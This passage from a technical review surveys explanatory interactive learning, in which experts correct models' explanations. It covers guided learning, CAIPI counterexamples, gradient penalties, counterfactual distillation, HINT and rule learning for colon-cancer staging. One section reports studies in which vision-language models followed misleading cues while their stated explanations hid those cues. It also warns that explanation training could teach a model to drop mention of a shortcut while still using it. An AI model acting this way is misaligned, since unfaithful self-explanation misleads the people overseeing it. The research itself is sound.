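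On the artificial data, guided learning reached an average F1 of 0.70, against 0.52 for choosing uncertain cases. On most of the ordinary datasets the two were close. Popordanoska and colleagues tested guided learning only with a simulated user, which found mistakes by comparing predictions with the true labels. The results changed little when this user was less attentive and chose the worst rule only 50–80% of the time. But experts judging contested cases have no true labels to consult, and two doctors might disagree about whether the hepatitis rule is a mistake. The summary would at least let both see which general rule the model seems to follow.

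### Whether the explanation matches the model

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model's output depends on. The rules in guided learning are only approximately faithful, since their predictions sometimes differ from those of the classifier they summarise. Teso and colleagues warn that a flaw in an unfaithful explanation may not exist in the model, in which case correcting it wastes the user's effort. An unfaithful explanation can also omit a shortcut that the model does use, so the user doesn't know to correct it.

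Explanation methods can disagree about the same model. In Friedrich and colleagues' 2023 experiments on digits, gradient maps of the uncorrected network highlighted 23% of the area of the planted squares, and LIME highlighted 60%. After training with a penalty based on gradients, they highlighted 0% and 32%. The corrected network scored 98.8% on test images with scrambled squares, the same as a network trained without squares. It can hardly have depended much on the squares, so most of what LIME still highlighted was probably an artefact. A user who saw only the LIME maps would have kept correcting a problem that training had largely fixed.

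Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. They generate these explanations in the same way as their answers, and nothing guarantees that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked models for the colour of a polygon and then added misleading cues, either marks on the image or a written hint, that endorsed a wrong answer. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without cues. With the marks, it gave the endorsed wrong answer in 44 scenes, and 40 of the 44 explanations didn't mention the marks. When a written hint endorsed the same wrong answer as the marks, the errors rose to 49, but only 6 of the explanations mentioned neither cue. A measure of how often the model disclosed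 a cue would therefore have shown an improvement, although only 8 of the 49 explanations mentioned the marks.

The results varied between models and tasks. In small tests, GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and never mentioned the cues. It did not follow them on any of the 48 questions about recoloured photographs.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could state which inputs they depend on. In one task, a model named a film's genres from either the plot summary or the poster, predicted the answer it would give with both, and then answered with both. In the median test, the model predicted a different answer for 9.6% of films but gave one for 70.1%. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, which counted any difference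 in the list of genres as a change, but the answer still changed for 62.9% of films under a looser criterion.

Another of their results is more awkward for explanatory interactive learning, because it suggests that an expert could approve a model's explanation even where the answer had depended on something else. Human annotators had recorded which camera views contained the evidence for a set of driving questions. When the model's stated reasons singled out one group of cameras, it was the annotated group 97.3% of the time. The researchers also tested which group was enough by itself to reproduce the model's answer. When only one group was, it was the annotated group 86.9% of the time. The stated reasons therefore matched the annotations better than the model's behaviour did, although there were only 55 questions.

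Correcting an unfaithful explanation may therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If a radiologist objects whenever a written explanation cites the drain, and training rewards explanations that leave it out, the model could learn to stop mentioning the drain but still use it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that explanations and answers can change separately. When they instructed Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues, the number of wrong answers that mentioned no cue fell from 6 to 0 in 40 scenes, but the total number of wrong answers stayed at 39. They did not retrain the model, so this is only indirect evidence about corrections.

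A more direct check is to hide the drain and see whether the diagnosis changes. Javadov and colleagues' test also compares a model's answers with each other rather than with a correct label, so developers could use such checks even when experts disagree about the diagnosis.

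## Turning a correction into new training examples

A developer can hide a chest drain in a copy of an X-ray to see whether a model's diagnosis changes, and can also train the model on that copy. If the copy still shows a collapsed lung, it keeps the label "collapsed lung". A model that relied on the drain will tend to misclassify the copy until training reduces that reliance. A copy with the marked part changed and the label kept is called a *counterexample*.

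### The CAIPI algorithm

Teso and Kersting based their 2018 algorithm on counterexamples. They called it CAIPI, after the caipirinha, because both contain limes (the algorithm uses LIME). It starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats these steps:

1. Train the model on the labelled cases.
2. Choose an unlabelled case, typically one on which the model is uncertain.
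3. Show the user the prediction and its LIME explanation.
4. Ask for the correct label if the prediction is wrong, or for the irrelevant parts if only the explanation is wrong.
5. For each irrelevant part, make a set number of copies of the case in which only that part differs, and give them the label the user has just confirmed.
6. Add the case and its copies to the labelled cases.

In step 5, the program can fill the marked part with random values, a fixed alternative, or the same part of another training case from the same class.

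Like LIME, CAIPI works with any kind of model, because the correction changes only the training data. To see why the copies help, suppose a model scores an X-ray as *a* × (lung edge visible) + *b* × (drain visible), where each feature is 1 or 0. Two versions of the X-ray that differ only in the drain have scores that differ by *b*. Both versions have the same label, so training tends to bring their scores together, which moves *b* toward 0.

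Teso and Kersting report three experiments on this in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, the 2019 version of their paper. In the main one, they turned 70,000 pictures of ten types of clothing into a decoy dataset by adding grey squares like those in Decoy MNIST. A neural network scored 48.2% on the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomised square raised this to 82.1%. Three copies raised it to 85.1%, and five to 85.8%. Ross and colleagues' method, which penalises the network's gradients, reached 85.3%. The experiment tested the copies but not the whole loop, because the program corrected every training picture in exactly the right place.

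Another experiment used Ross and colleagues' toy images, in which the corner rule and the top-middle rule always agree. Teso and Kersting picked one rule and had a simulated user mark any highlighted pixel that didn't belong to it. They tried this with two support vector machines, classifiers that separate classes with a weighted sum of features. The corrections clearly moved the one designed to use few features toward the chosen rule, but had little effect on the other, which tends to spread its weights over many features. CAIPI can therefore run with any model but doesn't always improve it.

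In the last experiment, a classifier sorted online posts about atheism and Christianity. Corrections steadily improved its explanations, but an algorithm had decided which words were relevant, so the result is weak evidence of how well corrections from people would work.

In *CAIPI in Practice* (2022), Slany, Ott and colleagues tried the method on medical images without planting a shortcut. Their network distinguished chest from abdomen CT scans, starting with 100 labelled scans and adding 100 more one at a time. Its best accuracy was 96.0% with no counterexamples, and 95.4%, 94.5% and 96.8% with one, three and five per correction. The explanations showed no clear improvement either. The network may have had no shortcut to unlearn. The counterexamples also differed from the test scans, which were roughly centred, because the program made them by cutting out the relevant region, then resizing,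 rotating and moving it.

### Copies are needed on both sides

Suppose a training set has 100 pneumonia images that all have a patch in the corner and 100 healthy images without one. A radiologist marks the patch as irrelevant, and the developer adds a copy of each pneumonia image with the patch removed. The second row of the table shows the result.

| Training set | Pneumonia with patch | Healthy with patch | Pneumonia without patch | Healthy without patch | Chance of pneumonia given a patch | Chance of pneumonia given no patch |
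|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding pneumonia copies without the patch | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After also adding healthy copies with the patch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the first set of copies, the absence of a patch no longer indicates a healthy patient, but its presence still guarantees pneumonia, so a model can keep using the patch and be right every time it appears. The patch stops carrying any information about the label only when healthy images with a patch are added.

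Counterexamples should therefore show each class with every value of the shortcut, including the values that normally go with other classes. But one of CAIPI's options for step 5 would fill the corner of a pneumonia image with the corner of another pneumonia image, which puts the patch back.

The healthy copies are also harder to obtain. A radiologist looking at a healthy image has no patch to mark, and highlighted regions cannot show that a model relied on something being absent. The developer therefore has to turn "this patch is irrelevant" into a general instruction and paste patches into healthy images. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) points out a related limit of CAIPI, whose copies correct only features wrongly shown as relevant.

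Removing a shortcut takes more copies when it has more than two values. In the clothing experiment, each of the ten shades stood for one type of clothing. If the randomised squares had used those shades equally often, one copy per picture would have left 55% of the pictures with a given shade showing the matching type. Five copies would have left 25%, compared with 10% if shade were uninformative. This fits the rise in accuracy as Teso and Kersting added copies. Removing the information completely would take nine copies of each picture, one in each of the other shades.

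An expert also reviews only a fraction of the data. Suppose there are 5,000 pneumonia images with the patch and 5,000 healthy ones without it, and the developer makes copies only for the 50 of each that the expert has reviewed. The patch then appears in 5,000 pneumonia images and 50 healthy ones, so 99% of the images with a patch still show pneumonia. For the copies to have much effect, the developer needs a way to find the patch in the images the expert never saw.

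### Letting a generator find the shortcut

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which doesn't require the user to mark anything. A diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing noise step by step, edits each training image until the classifier switches to the other answer. A teacher then compares the edited image with the original and judges whether the edit changed the true class.

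Suppose the generator adds a corner patch to a healthy image and the classifier switches to "pneumonia". The teacher sees that the lungs are unchanged, so the program adds the edited image to the training set with the label "healthy". The calculation above lacked images of this kind. If the edit had clouded the lung instead, the true class would have changed and the program would have discarded the image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that discarded images typically resemble cases that are already common in the training set.

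Bender and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. The first four had 1,000 images each and a very strong shortcut. Each score in the table is the average accuracy across four groups (each class with and without the shortcut), so a classifier that uses only the shortcut scores about 50%.

| Dataset | What defines the class | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Best other method | Counterfactual knowledge distillation |
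|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | Brightness of the square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Faces, smiling or not | Smile | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Faces, blond or not | Hair colour | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue, cancerous or not | Cancer cells | Hospital that made the image | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

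The other methods made random edits, gave more weight to rare groups, or suppressed the shortcut inside the network. Most of them had perfect information about which images contained the shortcut, which Bender and colleagues describe as a disadvantage for their own method. But their method also had privileged help, because its teacher in these tests was a second classifier, trained on data without the artificial shortcut, that stood in for a human expert. A hospital with such a classifier could simply use it. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on the artificial squares, where it also improved the classifier.

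The follicle images come from a test of whether chemicals given to rats harm the ovaries of their female offspring. The classifier has to distinguish primordial follicles, which have a single flat layer of cells around the egg, from growing ones, which have more. Growing follicles are usually larger, so size alone would classify 82% of the 1,507 images correctly, all except 155 large primordial follicles and 117 small growing ones. Before correction, the generator could change the classifier's answer by changing the follicle's size, but afterwards it had to change the inner cells.

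The advantage over other methods on this dataset is uncertain. Delzer and Bender, one of whom led the 2025 study, report the same 83.9% for counterfactual knowledge distillation. But they report 82.7%, higher than the earlier figure, for a method that retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. Their test set had only about a dozen small growing follicles, so one more or one fewer correct answer in that group would change the average by about two points. Counterfactual knowledge distillation scored highest in six of nine test settings.

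### Poor edits and too many of them

CAIPI suits shortcuts that occupy a small, separate part of the image. Users can't crop out a follicle's size or the colour that a hospital's stains give to a whole slide. A generator can change such features, but not reliably. Delzer and Bender tested a version of the tissue data in which only one class was strongly tied to a hospital. After correction, average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

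The results depend heavily on the quality of the generator. When Bender and colleagues replaced theirs with three others on the original tissue data, accuracy was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than without correction. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that even the group's preferred generator often changed a classifier's answer by painting masks and odd textures onto faces. When their newer generator was used to add railway tracks to photographs of trains, it often redrew the whole scene, sometimes leaving no train, in which case the image can't keep its old label. A medical edit could fail less visibly, for example by removing a drain and also blurring the edge of the collapsed lung beside it.

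The number of copies is also a practical problem. With CAIPI, marking ten parts of an image and making five copies for each part adds 50 images for one reviewed case. Delzer and Bender made four edits per image, or 4,000 for a set of 1,000 images. At the 0.02 edits per second the 2026 paper gives for the older generator, that takes about 55 hours on one graphics processor. A teacher may then have thousands of pairs to judge.

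The newer generator would need a little over three hours for 4,000 tissue images. It also groups edits by what they change, so a teacher can judge each group once. Judging by group worked as well as judging every edit on the artificial squares. On the blond-hair task, judging by group removed 20.9% of the classifier's remaining error, compared with 32.7% when a classifier acting as teacher judged each edit separately.

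### Copying a disputed label

Every counterexample repeats the original's label, even if experts dispute it. Suppose two X-rays show the same ambiguous faint line. One radiologist labelled the first "collapsed lung", and another labelled the second "no collapsed lung". The first X-ray also shows a drain. A reviewer marks two parts of the drain as irrelevant, and for each part CAIPI adds five copies of the X-ray as counterexamples. The training data now contain 11 images with the line labelled "collapsed lung" and one labelled "no collapsed lung", so the apparent chance of a collapse has risen from 50% to 92%. It rose only because one of the patients had a drain, although nobody learned anything new about the line.

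CAIPI makes these copies only when the reviewer agrees with the model's prediction. On disputed cases, the copies therefore reinforce the answer the model already gave.

A developer could prevent this by giving the original and its ten copies a weight of 1/11 each, so that together they count as one case. The copies could also carry a soft label based on a panel's votes, but without the lower weights, the panel's opinion would still count 11 times. However, the lower weights also reduce the influence of the correction about the drain.

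These remedies work only if the edit doesn't change the disputed evidence. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, the generator may change that evidence. Suppose it erases the faint line, and the classifier switches from "collapsed lung" to "no collapsed lung". A radiologist who reads the line as the edge of the lung will say the true class has changed, so the program discards the image and the model learns nothing from it. A colleague who diagnosed the collapse from other signs will say the true class has not changed, so the program adds the image to the training set, labeled "collapsed lung", which teaches the model to disregard the line.

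Unreliable judgments can reduce a classifier to chance-level performance, as happened when Bender and colleagues had a teacher accept or reject edits at random on the artificial squares. Medical experts agree far more often than random judges would, but the study did not include teachers who partly disagree. A developer could have several experts judge each edit and use only the edits on which they agree, but the model would then get few corrections for the hardest cases.

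## Penalising the model for using what the user marked

A developer can also teach a model to disregard a chest drain without making edited copies of the X-ray. The training data stay the same, but training now minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for relying on the region the user marked. Because no copies repeat the X-ray's label, a disputed label counts only once. But experts can also dispute the mark, and the penalty applies whether or not the mark is right.

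### The loss

Ross and colleagues write each correction as a *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros with a one on every part of the input that the model should not use. Training then minimises

Loss = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σ (Aₙⱼ gₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

where

- n numbers the training cases, j the inputs within a case (such as pixels) and k the possible answers
- yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct label for case n, and 0 otherwise
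- ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k
- Aₙⱼ is the mask, 1 if the user marked input j of case n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise
- gₙⱼ is the explanation, the rate at which the log probabilities of all the answers, added together, change as input j changes
- θᵢ are the model's internal parameters
- λ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

The first sum is the ordinary prediction error. A case adds 0.11 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. The second sum adds up the squared values of the explanation inside the mask. A case that nobody has reviewed has a mask of zeros, so it adds nothing to this sum. The last sum is a standard penalty on large parameters.

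Ross and colleagues penalise gradients of log probabilities because these worked best in practice. Unlike the probabilities, the summed log probabilities do not level off when the model is confident. They shrink gradients on irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge them on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. They also keep the marked inputs in the data, since human marks may be imprecise. A loose outline around a drain, for instance, might include part of the lung's edge.

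Developers usually choose a setting like λ by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but that would mislead them here because the held-out X-rays contain the same drains. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the prediction error and the explanation penalty are about equal, which meant a λ of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Missing this balance by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger λ reduced the network to guessing.

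The user does not have to mark every case. On the toy images in which two rules always agree, marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, switched the network to the other rule. When every small batch of training images included some marked ones, 50 marked images were enough.

### A correct mark and a mistaken one

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in a model that predicts a number y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient of the prediction with respect to x₂ is the weight w₂, so when a user marks x₂, the penalty adds λw₂² to the loss. The rest of the loss is the average squared difference between y and the prediction, with no penalty on large parameters.

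Let x₁ stand for the edge of a collapsed lung and x₂ for a drain. In the training data the two are always equal to each other and to y, and their average square is 1. The loss is then

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λw₂²

Without the penalty, any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions on the training data, including 0.5 and 0.5. Adding the penalty with any positive λ means the loss reaches zero only when w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, and the training predictions remain perfect. For a new patient with a collapse but no drain (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0), the model with equal weights predicts 0.5 and the corrected model predicts 1.

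Now let y = x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The user marks x₂ by mistake. The loss becomes

(1 − w₁)² + (0.5 − w₂)² + λw₂²

The best w₁ is still 1. Setting the derivative with respect to w₂ to zero gives −2(0.5 − w₂) + 2λw₂ = 0, so w₂ = 0.5/(1 + λ). The prediction error is (0.5 − w₂)².

| λ | Weight on x₂ | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
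| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.2025 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.25 |

The variance of y is 1.25, so strictly enforcing a mistaken mark leaves a fifth of it unexplained. Marking the drain did no harm because x₁ carried the same information, but here x₁ cannot replace x₂.

The penalty can remove most of a feature's weight even when experts disagree about it. Suppose that λ is 9 and only half of the reviewers mark x₂, with each reviewing an equal share of the cases. The other half consider x₂ good evidence, but they can't oppose the mark because a zero in the mask has no effect on the loss. The penalty halves on average, which gives w₂ = 0.5/(1 + 4.5) = 0.09. This is an 82% reduction in the weight, and the error is 0.17, not much lower than if everyone had marked x₂.

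A rise in prediction error doesn't prove that a mark was mistaken. If drains help to predict the label in one hospital's X-rays, penalising their use will raise the error on those X-rays even if the mark was correct. One alternative is to train several models and compare them. Ross and colleagues did this without any marks, by penalising each new model for using the inputs on which the previous ones had relied most. On digits with grey squares, the second model was already as accurate as one trained on digits without squares. Developers could adapt this to disputed marks by training one model for each opinion and showing the experts how the models differ.

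### Infected leaves on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to a shortcut that arose by accident. They trained networks to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They sprayed plants with spores, cut discs from the leaves 9 to 19 days later, laid the discs on agar (a nutrient jelly) and imaged them daily for five days. They collected 504 images of healthy leaves and 1,906 of infected ones, only about half of which showed visible spots. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many narrow bands of light, including some in the near infrared.

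One network, trained on the full hyperspectral images, reached an accuracy of 99%, and another, trained on ordinary colour versions, reached 89%. These figures average the accuracy on healthy and infected leaves, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers found 99% suspicious for such a difficult task and examined the network's Grad-CAM maps. The network used the leaf itself when the leaf was healthy, but used the agar around it when the leaf was infected, even if the leaf had obvious spots. The agar did reflect light differently in the two groups.

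A plant biologist decided that the background is always a wrong reason for a prediction. This one judgement supplied a mask for every image, with ones everywhere outside the leaf. The agar in the background may have been a real by-product of infection, but it would not help in a field, so the decision to mark it as wrong also depended on where people would use the model.

The team retrained the networks with a penalty on gradients at the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses, rather than on gradients for individual pixels. They had no images without the shortcut, so they made some by replacing the background with a uniform average.

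| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

The agar in those test images still indicated the correct label, so the fall from 99% to 95% is not evidence that the network had become worse at recognising the disease. With the background replaced, the corrected network did better. Its maps now lay entirely on the leaf, often on the spots, and it could still classify leaves without visible symptoms.

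The colour network was harder to correct. The team tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network always used the background to some extent. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images lacked. A penalty can redirect a model to other evidence only if the data contain that evidence.

The cleaner maps are weaker evidence than the tests with replaced backgrounds, because the team chose λ by looking at the maps. The labels were beyond dispute, since the researchers had infected the plants themselves, but Schramowski and colleagues note that even an expert cannot be sure what a valid explanation would look like early in the disease. The biologist could still rule out the background, which was all the penalty required.

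### Other explanations and rewards

The same kind of loss works with other explanations, as long as training can calculate how they change with the model's parameters.

One variant uses influence functions, which calculate how a model's parameters change when one training case counts slightly more (*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, 2017). In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) multiply a simplified version by the ordinary gradient, so a marked pixel adds to the penalty only if the prediction is sensitive to it and changing it in the training case would also change what the model learns. On the digits with grey squares, their network recovered after fewer passes through the data than with a gradient penalty, but the whole run took nine minutes instead of seven. Friedrich and colleagues found that the method was slow and hard to tune,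 and that its accuracy collapsed with arbitrary masks.

Shao and colleagues also let users mark a relevant input with −1 in the mask, which would give the dissenting reviewers in the example above a way to object. But their published formula squares each entry, so −1 has the same effect as 1. For their toy images, they used only 0 and 1 in the mask.

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) applies the penalty to contributions calculated by *contextual decomposition*. This method follows a chosen group of pixels through the network layer by layer and splits the final score into the group's contribution and everything else. The user can set the target for the group's contribution to zero. Training this way needs only slightly more memory than normal, whereas a gradient penalty more than doubles the memory because it requires the gradient of a gradient. Contextual decomposition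 can also address combinations of inputs. The team pushed a network to recognise digits by shape instead of colour by setting the target for each individual pixel's contribution to zero.

Rieger and colleagues' medical test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. A program found the patches by looking for areas whose colour was far from typical white skin, a rule that would need adjusting for darker skin. On images without patches, the correction raised the AUC only from 0.87 to 0.89, and leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.88. Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, though memory limits had prevented Rieger's team from tuning that method fully. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels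 do.

HINT, by contrast, rewards the use of relevant regions. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Taking a HINT* for models that answer questions about photographs. These models often rely on the question's wording, answering "yellow", for example, whenever asked about the colour of bananas. For about 6% of the questions, the researchers had records of which parts of a blurred photograph people chose to sharpen before answering. HINT compares regions in pairs. If people relied more on the bananas than on the fruit stand, but the network's gradients give the bananas an importance of 0.1 and the stand 0.6, the loss rises by the difference, 0.5. The method compares rankings because the network's scores have no fixed scale.

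HINT improved accuracy by seven percentage points on a test designed so that the usual answers in training were often wrong. But in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the experiment with the wrong regions. Accuracy was 40.1% without HINT, 48.2% with the regions people had used, 48.0% with the regions they had ignored and 48.1% with random ones. Accuracy on the training questions fell by ten points or more in every version. A term that only pushed every answer's score toward zero worked as well. HINT's extra term seems to have helped by making it harder for the network to memorise the usual answers, which any interference would do.

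Higher accuracy after a correction therefore does not prove that the expert marked the right thing. Friedrich and colleagues saw a similar effect with contextual decomposition, where arbitrary masks helped almost as much as correct ones on the digits. When experts disagree about the marks, a developer should at least check that each expert's marks work better than random ones.

### Why a correction can teach more than a label

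A label rules out models that get that case wrong. A correction can also rule out models that get every case right but rely on the marked feature. In the drain example, the labels allowed any two weights that added up to 1, and the mark left only one pair.

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, develop this idea into a mathematical guarantee. They treat a correction as a constraint on the explanation, such as "the gradient for this pixel must be near zero". If training finds the model with the fewest errors on n labelled cases among those that satisfy the constraints, then with high probability

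error on new cases ≤ error of the best model still allowed + 2R + a sampling term

R is the *Rademacher complexity* of the allowed models, a measure of how well they can fit random labels on n cases. If a set of models can fit almost any labels, a good fit to the training labels is weak evidence that a model will work on new cases. Corrections shrink the set, which lowers R, so training needs fewer labels. The sampling term also falls as n grows.

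For a linear model with very many inputs, suppose the constraint gives the direction of the correct weights to within 0.1 radians, or about six degrees. This cuts the bound on R to about a tenth. Since the bound falls with the square root of n, the same reduction from labels alone would take 100 times as many labels. Crossing out a drain provides much less information than the direction does, because the direction fixes the relative weight of every input. Ross and colleagues came closer to providing that much information on their toy images, by marking every pixel except the corners. Their network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

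The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The labelled cases and the cases with corrections are independent random samples from the population on which the model will be used. Choosing the most uncertain cases for review violates this.
- A model that satisfies the constraints on the reviewed cases will nearly satisfy them on new ones. This is plausible for "ignore drains" if the reviewed X-rays show enough kinds of drain, but it does not hold for arbitrary constraints.
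- Training finds the best allowed model, which nobody can ensure for a large neural network.

The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same population. It can explain why corrections reduce the number of labels needed, but not why a corrected model does better at another hospital where fewer patients have drains. In the drain example, neither the corrected nor the uncorrected model makes errors on the original population.

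Pukdee and colleagues allow for imperfect corrections. They let a model violate the constraints slightly, and the best possible model may violate them too. But if the developer strictly enforces a wrong correction, there may be no good model left to choose. The benefit of having fewer models to choose from has to outweigh that loss.

With few labels, penalising the model for using a feature can reduce prediction error even when the user marked that feature by mistake. In the example with the mistaken mark, ignoring x₂ adds 0.25 to the prediction error. Suppose the labels also contain random noise with a variance of 5. Estimating the weight on x₂ from n cases then adds roughly 5/n to the error. With 10 cases that is 0.5, so the model does better without x₂, even though x₂ is valid evidence. With 100 cases it is only 0.05, so the model does better with x₂. This suggests that developers should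 enforce a disputed mark less strictly as they collect more labels.

Experiments support this. Pukdee and colleagues classified YouTube comments and Yelp reviews with help from crude rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Constraints based on a single imperfect rule improved accuracy in most of their comparisons. But constraints can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. Ross and colleagues marked the corners of their toy images, which ruled out one of the two valid rules for classifying them. Accuracy was then lower until the training set was large enough for the network to learn the other rule, which was probably harder.

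### Explanation losses for vision-language models

By 2026, researchers were adding similar loss terms to the training of vision-language models. These models divide an image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and pass those lists through the language model along with the words of the question. Ordinary training scores only the words of the answer, so a patch that shows a cat may gradually lose its association with "cat".

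Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, train the patches directly. The *logit lens* takes the final step that turns the model's internal numbers into word probabilities and applies it to each patch. The result is a map of how strongly each part of the image is associated with a word. Given a box around the cat, their loss is

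(average of −log p over patches in the box) + (average of −log(1 − p) over all other patches)

where p is a patch's probability for "cat". It rewards the association inside the box and penalises it everywhere else. They add half of this loss to the ordinary one.

They tested this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The maps matched the objects much better than after ordinary training, and Qwen's accuracy on questions about whether an object was in a photograph rose from 90.5% to 93.9%. Performance on general questions about images hardly changed.

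The boxes came from existing collections of everyday photographs, so nobody was responding to the model's explanations. The link between the map and the answer is also indirect, because Esmaeilkhani and Latecki apply the loss after the last layer. The answer can no longer draw on the patches there, so the loss can affect answers only by changing the earlier layers. Selvaraju and colleagues found in 2019 that training attention to match people's did not stop a model from relying on the wording of the question, because later layers could still produce an answer without using the image.

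With a medical image, the loss could also hide a disagreement. Suppose an X-ray has 500 patches and two radiologists each draw a box of five patches around the edge of a collapsed lung, but in different places. For a patch in the first radiologist's box, that radiologist's loss gives −log p a weight of 1/5, because it averages over the five patches in the box. The second radiologist's loss gives −log(1 − p) a weight of 1/495, because it averages over the 495 patches outside the second box. Their sum is lowest when p is 0.99, and the same holds in the other box. The model would learn to associate both places with a collapsed lung with near certainty, although each radiologist chose only one of them. Giving the two opinions equal weight in every patch would lead to a p of 0.5 in both boxes, which would keep the disagreement visible.

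## Turning a correction into a logical constraint

Pathologists stage colon cancer partly by how far the tumour has grown into the bowel wall. A tumour that has passed through the muscle layer and reached fat is more serious than one still in the inner lining, even if the two microscope scans contain the same tissues. To correct a model that misses this difference, a pathologist must refer to the contact between tumour and fat, which a mask over pixels cannot express.

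In *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine*, Schmid and Finzel (2020) let the pathologist correct a written rule instead. Each correction becomes a constraint, a condition that every rule the model learns afterwards must satisfy. They developed the method at the University of Bamberg in the Transparent Medical Expert Companion, a project on explainable diagnosis that the German research ministry funded from 2018 to 2021.

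### Relations and absences

Suppose an overlay highlights a tumour and the fat beside it. The model may be using the contact between them, or it may assign the same stage to any scan that contains both tissues. The overlay would look the same either way, and the pathologist would have nothing to cross out because both tissues are relevant.

Highlighting also handles absence badly. Finzel (2024) points out in *Human-Centered Explanations* that an image has the same number of pixels whether or not they show the object of interest. A missing tissue therefore has no region to colour. Some overlays use a second colour for evidence against the diagnosis, but the viewer still has to work out which property is missing, according to Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid (2020) in *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support*. Schmid (2021), in *Reconciling Knowledge-Based and Data-Driven AI for Human-in-the-loop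 Machine Learning*, adds that quantities are hard to highlight too, such as the fact that all the air holes in a metal part are smaller than a millimetre. Both absence and quantity are easy to express in a sentence.

### Learning a rule from scans

*Inductive logic programming* is machine learning that produces readable logical rules from examples and background knowledge. The examples are cases that belong to a class and cases that do not. The background knowledge consists of facts about each case and general definitions. For one scan, the facts might be that it contains areas t1 and f1, that t1 is tumour, that f1 is fat and that t1 touches f1. One general definition, from the Bamberg group, is that two areas touch if they share at least one boundary point but no interior points. The learner searches for rules that cover all the cases in the class and none of the others.

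Schmid and Finzel's example is a simplified rule for pT3, the stage in which the tumour has grown past the muscle into fat. In shortened notation, it reads:

`pT3(Scan) :- contains(Scan, X), tumour(X), touches(X, Y), fat(Y).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". A scan is therefore pT3 if some tissue X in it is tumour and X touches another tissue, Y, that is fat.

Six invented scans illustrate how a program finds such a rule:

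| Scan | Contains tumour | Contains mucosa (inner lining) | Tumour touches fat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | pT3 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | pT3 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | not pT3 |
| 4 | no | yes | no | not pT3 |
| 5 | yes | no | no | pT3 |
| 6 | yes | no | no | pT3 |

Schmid and Finzel used Aleph, an established program for inductive logic programming. Aleph picks one pT3 scan, say scan 1, and builds the most specific rule that fits it, which here includes all three conditions. It then searches for a better rule by leaving conditions out. Suppose it scores each rule by the number of pT3 scans it covers minus the number of other scans:

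| Rule for pT3 | pT3 scans covered | Other scans covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains tumour | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Tumour touches fat | 2 | 0 | 2 |
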